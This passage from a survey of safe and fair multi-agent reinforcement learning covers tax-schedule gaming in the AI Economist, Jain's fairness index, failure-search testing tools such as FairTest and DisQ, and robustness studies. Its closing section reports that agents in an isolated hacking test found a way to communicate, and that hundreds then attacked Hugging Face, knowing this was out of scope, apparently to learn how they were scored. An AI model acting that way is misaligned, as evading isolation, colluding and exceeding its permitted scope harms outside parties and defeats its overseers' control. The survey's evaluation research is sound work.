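Part of the advantage over Saez's formula probably arises because the agents depend on each other. In the four-agent economy, a higher tax rate on large incomes also lowered the earnings of the two least skilled agents, whose incomes were far below that bracket. The best builder bought fewer materials from them, and prices fell.

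Agents with high incomes also exploited the learned tax schedule. It had lower rates in some higher brackets, so they learned to earn a lot in one year and little in the next. For example, if the tax were 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above that, an agent that earned 100 in each of two years would pay 100 in total, while one that earned 200 in one year and nothing in the other would pay 60. Zheng, Trott and colleagues didn't observe this under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, where the rates only rise with income. Despite the gaming, welfare was higher under the learned taxes than under the alternatives.

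Agents in the simulation can't leave the scheme, which matters because their owners might otherwise withdraw them. In the example with a 50% tax, the first agent has 12 without the scheme and 9.5 with it, so its owner would withdraw it if they could. The tax on the other two would then raise 4.5, and the second agent would end up with 5.25 instead of its original 6. Its owner would also want to withdraw it, leaving nobody to share with the third.

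*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the results depend on the welfare function and on agents being unable to respond in ways the model leaves out. Hiding income would be one such response. Even the ranking of the older tax systems depended on the welfare function. Saez's formula always beat the US-style schedule on weighted utility but often lost to it on equality times total income. Zheng, Trott and colleagues warn that their results are "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

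### Fairness before and after transfers

A payment-based method can count as fair or unfair depending on whether the returns include the payments. Suppose two agents in Cleanup pick 12 apples each while two others clean the river, and each picker then gives half its reward to a different cleaner. Before the payments, the returns are 12, 12, 0 and 0, and Jain's index is 0.5. Afterwards, each agent has 6, and the index is 1.

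Kim and Sycara count only the rewards that come from the task itself, so they would use the first figure. They object that a cleaner never gets to collect apples, and that a gift isn't the reward the agents were meant to earn. They cite earlier work that reported better fairness after adding gifts to rewards. The AI Economist also measures equality after taxes and redistribution. As its planner learned, income after tax became more equal, but the distribution of income before tax barely changed, so by Kim and Sycara's standard the learned taxes would have done little for fairness.

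Whether a measure of fairness should count transferred rewards seems to depend on whether the recipient can use them. If the rewards are money, a paid cleaner is as well off as a picker with the same amount, and counting only apples would make any division of labour look unfair. If a reward represents something agents can't transfer, such as a passenger arriving on time, a gift changes only a number used in training and doesn't make the passenger any less late.

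Neither measure includes effort. In the untaxed version of the AI Economist's economy, the most skilled agent earned the most but also worked the most, so equal incomes could leave it worse off than the others. The planner that maximised equality times total income ignored this extra work, while the one that maximised weighted utility counted labour as a reduction in utility.

The timing of penalties makes no difference when they work purely as threats. If every agent keeps to its contract, or every leader cooperates in the last step, agents transfer no reward.

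## Testing trained agents for unsafe and unfair behaviour

Researchers usually test safe and fair training methods by running the trained agents many times and reporting the mean return, cost or evenness of rewards. These averages can look good even if the agents behave badly in a few episodes, in states they rarely reached during training, or with new partners.

Running more random episodes is a slow way to find rare failures. If a team fails once in 1,000 episodes on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random episodes will contain no failure. It takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Even then, the estimate holds only if the agents later face the same mix of starting states and partners. Testers therefore often search for failures deliberately instead of relying on random episodes.

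### Searching for functional failures

*Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MASTest, a tool that searches for functional failures, in which the team fails at its task. MASTest changes the agents' actions in states that have often led to failure in earlier runs. It also favours runs in which single agents or the whole team behave in new ways, so that it doesn't keep finding the same failure. On average, the failures it found were 30% to 104% further apart than those found by other methods in a cooperative navigation task, and 74% to 370% further apart in the video game StarCraft II.

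These figures measure how varied the failures are, not how likely or serious they are. MASTest alters the agents' actions, so some of the failures it finds may depend on a mistake that the trained agents wouldn't make on their own.

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for failures that occur without interference. Its method, DisQ, compares the agents' Q-values, which estimate future return. If one agent in a team game expects a return of 100 from a starting state and another expects 20, at least one estimate is wrong, and the agents may be about to act in conflicting ways. DisQ adds up these gaps over all pairs of agents. It first measures the total gap in 25 ordinary episodes, then runs new starting states only if their total gap is higher than about 90% of the totals from those episodes.

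This worked well in a task where one agent names a target and another has to walk to it. When each agent had its own network, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes. DisQ combined with a genetic algorithm, which generates new starting states from those with the worst returns, found 1,008 in 4,444 episodes. In a navigation task with three agents that shared a network, however, the starting states that DisQ picked from random ones led to failure less often than average (3.4% against 5.0%). DisQ also needs a separate Q-value estimate from each agent, so it can't test agents trained with MAPPO.

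In these comparisons, a failure is an episode whose return is among the worst 5% in random testing. Gross and colleagues also use a second definition, in which an episode fails if its return is more than two standard deviations below the policy's own mean. By that definition, their trained policies failed in 0% to 5.6% of random episodes.

Both standards are relative, so they are poor measures of safety. In one of the games, a knight and a wizard hold off zombies, and the episode ends if either dies or a zombie gets past. Every episode that Gross and colleagues recorded ended this way, yet at most 5.6% fell two standard deviations below the mean. A team that does equally badly every time has no failures by this measure. Counting specific events, such as collisions, would test safety better, and Gross and colleagues note that DisQ can work with failures defined this way.

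### Searching for unfair episodes

*FairTest* applies the same idea to fairness. It sets the failure threshold for Jain's index at 0.80 for a navigation task and a predator-prey game, and at 0.67 for a foraging game. It bases these values on ordinary episodes of the trained policies, so that failures are clearly unfair but not too common. With three agents, the index is 0.67 when, for example, two share the reward equally and the third gets nothing.

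The search gives each episode three scores, and prefers episodes with low values:

- **Measured fairness** is Jain's index of the actual rewards.
- **Predicted fairness** is the probability that the episode is fair, according to a classifier trained on earlier episodes.
- **Decision uncertainty** is the sum of the squared probabilities of an agent's actions, averaged over agents and steps. With two actions, it is 0.5 if both are equally likely and 0.82 if the odds are 90 to 10. A low score means that a small disturbance could easily change what the agents do.

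A run of FairTest has three rounds. Each round starts with 7,500 random episodes, of which the tool keeps 1,500 based on predicted fairness and decision uncertainty. It then produces three generations of new episodes by mutation and crossover. Mutation goes back to a random step in an episode, changes the agents' positions and velocities, and lets the policy continue from there. Crossover joins the start of one episode to the end of another, at a step where the agents' Q-values are roughly the same. A joined episode may be impossible because its second part may begin in a state that the first part doesn't reach, so FairTest runs these episodes after the search to check them.

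Without reward information, the predictor scored 0.882 and 0.852 on the two predator-prey policies, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With that information, it scored 0.997 and 0.955, but the inputs then included each agent's total reward and the coefficient of variation, from which anyone can calculate Jain's index directly. The lower scores better indicate how well the predictor can anticipate an unfair outcome.

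The designers tested policies trained with QMIX and with independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent learns its own Q-values. They compared FairTest with random testing, MASTest, GMT (which generates unusual starting states) and STARLA (a genetic search designed for single agents). The table shows the number of unfair episodes each method found, averaged over ten runs.

| Task and algorithm | Random | MASTest | GMT | STARLA | FairTest |
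| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation, IQL | 84 | 1 | 546 | 39 | 1,127 |
| Navigation, QMIX | 96 | 35 | 736 | 44 | 1,055 |
| Foraging, IQL | 4,702 | 4,323 | 6,576 | 2,304 | 20,592 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 4,707 | 4,040 | 6,369 | 1,555 | 19,403 |
| Predator-prey, IQL | 883 | 50 | 499 | 202 | 4,523 |
| Predator-prey, QMIX | 433 | 47 | 273 | 238 | 1,931 |

According to the abstract, FairTest has a statistically significant advantage over three baselines, but the results in the body of the paper show a significant advantage over all four. In each of the 24 comparisons, every FairTest run found more failures than every run of the other method. MASTest found fewer failures than random testing in all six cases, so a tool built to find functional failures may be poor at finding unfair episodes.

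The comparison may be uneven, though. Every method had a budget of 18,000 episodes per run, but FairTest found more failures than that in the foraging game, and its designers don't explain how. The budget may count only the episodes that the search keeps, since 1,500 episodes in four populations over three rounds make exactly 18,000. The random episodes at the start of each round add another 22,500.

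If so, FairTest may have run up to 40,500 episodes. At the rates in the table, GMT would find about 1,230 failures with IQL and 1,660 with QMIX in 40,500 episodes of the navigation task, which is more than FairTest found. FairTest would still find more failures in the other two games. In predator-prey with IQL, for example, random testing would find about 2,000 failures, fewer than half of FairTest's total.

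Most of FairTest's advantage comes from choosing which episodes to keep. Without that step, it found only 1,046 failures in predator-prey with IQL, not many more than random testing. Since the predictor can see the rewards of episodes that have already run, FairTest may largely be picking out unfair episodes and then testing variations on them. This is a sensible way to explore a known weakness, but it inflates the failure count. The evaluation therefore also measured how much of the state space the failures covered. FairTest covered the most in predator-prey, but GMT covered more than FairTest in three of the other four cases, despite finding far fewer failures.

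### What a low index proves

FairTest confirms each failure by running it, so a low index proves that the trained policy can divide rewards unevenly from at least one state. This refutes any claim that the agents always share evenly.

Finding an unfair episode through search doesn't show how often such episodes occur, or that the agents would ever reach the same state by themselves, since mutation moves them to new positions. Random testing gives a better idea of the frequency, with unfair outcomes in about 0.5% of episodes in the navigation task, 2% to 5% in predator-prey and 26% in foraging. If the search finds nothing, unfair episodes may still exist.

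The index also doesn't show whether the same agent always does worst or the agents take turns. Testers can tell these cases apart by recording which agent did worst each time.

An uneven split may also be justified. In the foraging game, one agent has a skill level of 2 and the others have a level of 1. Rewards in proportion to skill would pass the test with an index of 0.89, but a proportional split could fail in a team with larger differences in skill.

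In the navigation task, a low index may reflect a safety problem instead. Gross and colleagues describe the task as one where all agents share a penalty for uncovered landmarks, and each agent loses 1 for every collision it is in. If FairTest uses the same rewards, only collisions make the agents' returns differ. Suppose the shared penalty is 5 and two of the three agents collide 20 times. The returns are −25, −25 and −5, and the index is 0.79, so the episode fails. With a shared penalty of 20, the episode would pass despite the same collisions, because Jain's index rises when every agent's negative return falls by the same amount.

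### Noise, larger teams and new partners

Even a thorough search of a simulator can miss problems that arise when conditions change. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments for *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the largest study of such changes covered here. They tested three algorithms on 18 tasks with robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. The 13 kinds of disturbance included noisy observations, wrong actions and changes in physical properties such as mass.

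They distinguish between two qualities, and a team can have either without the other. **Robustness** is the return the agents achieve during a disturbance, such as when a power grid's sensors are noisy. **Resilience** is the return they achieve after the disturbance ends, starting from the state it left them in, such as when the grid has to recover from a blackout.

Teams that performed better in normal conditions also coped better with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Some teams could handle occasional wrong actions by every agent but failed when a single agent had noisy observations, so testing a team against one kind of disturbance doesn't show that it can cope with others.

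Li and colleagues also found that giving all agents the same network parameters can make a team less robust. Grupen and colleagues' Fair-E relies on shared parameters to give each pursuer an equal chance of making the capture, so it could make a team fairer but less robust. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and Li and colleagues measured only reward, not safety costs or fairness.

Reward alone is a poor indicator of unsafe behaviour. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) shows that disturbing what a few agents observe can raise safety costs while reward stays normal.

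Tests that **change the number of agents** have given encouraging results for safety. SS-MARL's policy, trained with three agents, still worked with 96, and Guo and colleagues' controller stayed almost entirely safe with up to 21. Fairness tests are harder to carry over to larger teams because Jain's index depends on team size. If one agent gets nothing and the rest share equally, a threshold of 0.80 would detect this only in teams of up to five.

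**New partners** can make a safe agent unsafe even if nothing else changes. Suppose two pairs of cars separately learn to cross the junction. In the first pair, car 1 learns to go and car 2 learns to wait, while the second pair learns the reverse. Neither pair crashes. But if car 1 from the first pair meets car 2 from the second, both go and each gets −50. If the other two cars meet, both wait and each gets only 4. Testing each car only with its original partner would reveal neither problem.

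Du and colleagues described this in 2023 as a challenge for both team games and mixed-motive games. An agent has to cooperate with partners who are willing to cooperate, but avoid exploitation by those who aren't. One approach is to train it with several types of partner. It then identifies a newcomer's type from the newcomer's past actions and chooses a suitable policy. This may work when agents meet repeatedly, but at the junction the first meeting could end in a crash. An agent that gave way to everyone it didn't know would be safer, but it would get 6 while its partners got 10.

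### Comparing results and leaving the simulator

These results are difficult to combine. FairTest and DisQ both use the navigation task Simple Spread, but their failure counts aren't comparable because a failure is an uneven split in FairTest and a low return in DisQ. Differences in settings also make algorithms difficult to compare. In half of the tasks that Li and colleagues studied, settings such as the learning rate influenced the results more than the algorithm did. Better settings alone improved robustness by an average of 35%. When a new safe or fair method beats an older one by a similar margin, more careful tuning may explain part of the difference.

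Safety and fairness researchers also tend to use different benchmarks. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo gives safety researchers a common set of tasks, but its agents are parts of one robot and share one reward, so it can't show whether rewards are divided fairly. Cleanup and Harvest give each agent its own reward but usually have no separate safety cost. *FairTest* cites one method, EcoFair-CH-MARL, that combines emission budgets with measures of fairness. Such combinations still seem uncommon, although a tester could often record both safety and fairness results in the same episodes. This would show, for instance, whether a team avoids collisions by making the same robot wait every time.

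Many of the tests also use only a few agents in simple games. FairTest mentions traffic control, warehouses and energy management as uses of MARL, but tests teams of three agents in three small environments. Li and colleagues call their environments "real-world", but these are simulators. Some use data from actual roads and power grids, and others model robots closely enough that trained policies can be transferred to physical ones. The results are therefore more relevant to practice than those from a grid world, but they don't show how drivers would respond to a traffic light that had learned to make them wait, or what happens when a sensor fails in a way the simulator doesn't include.

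A field trial in traffic, energy or robotics could provide evidence that trained agents behave safely and fairly, but a higher total reward wouldn't be enough to show this. Researchers would have to record near misses as well as accidents, and track waiting times or workloads for each person or machine. Serious accidents are likely to be rare, so a short trial without one would be weak evidence of safety.

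### Groups of language-model agents

Developers also build groups of agents from large language models, and these agents can use tools and message each other. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, note that existing benchmarks for these groups focus on results such as task success and reveal little about what happens during a run, which makes it hard to compare groups that work in different ways. Their test suite runs different systems through a common interface and records what the agents do, along with delays, costs and failures. Researchers could use these records to study how agents divide work, but they would have to define a fair division before judging whether the work was divided fairly.

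Research on testing language-model agents for fairness is still at an early stage. These agents often receive no reward while they work, so a tester has to measure something else, such as what the people they serve receive. Suppose two agents book meeting rooms for two employees who want the same ten popular slots. If one employee gets nine and the other gets one, Jain's index is 0.61. A tester could repeat the task, changing the names, the instructions or which agent goes first, to see who tends to get fewer slots.

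FairTest couldn't test language-model agents without changes. It uses Q-values to measure uncertainty and match similar states, and these agents don't normally provide them. Mutation also requires returning to an exact moment in an episode, which is difficult if the agents have already sent emails or changed records outside the test.

Agents can also harm people or organisations outside their task. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skill in which the agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was out of scope. METR concluded that the attack seemed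 mainly intended to find out how the test was scored.

The agents cooperated unusually well. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own task to produce information for the rest. They might have scored highly on a test that measured only how well they worked together or how evenly they shared the benefits. Hugging Face was an outside party, so its losses could have counted only under a cost budget that included harm to outsiders, and someone would also have had to monitor what the agents did outside the test.
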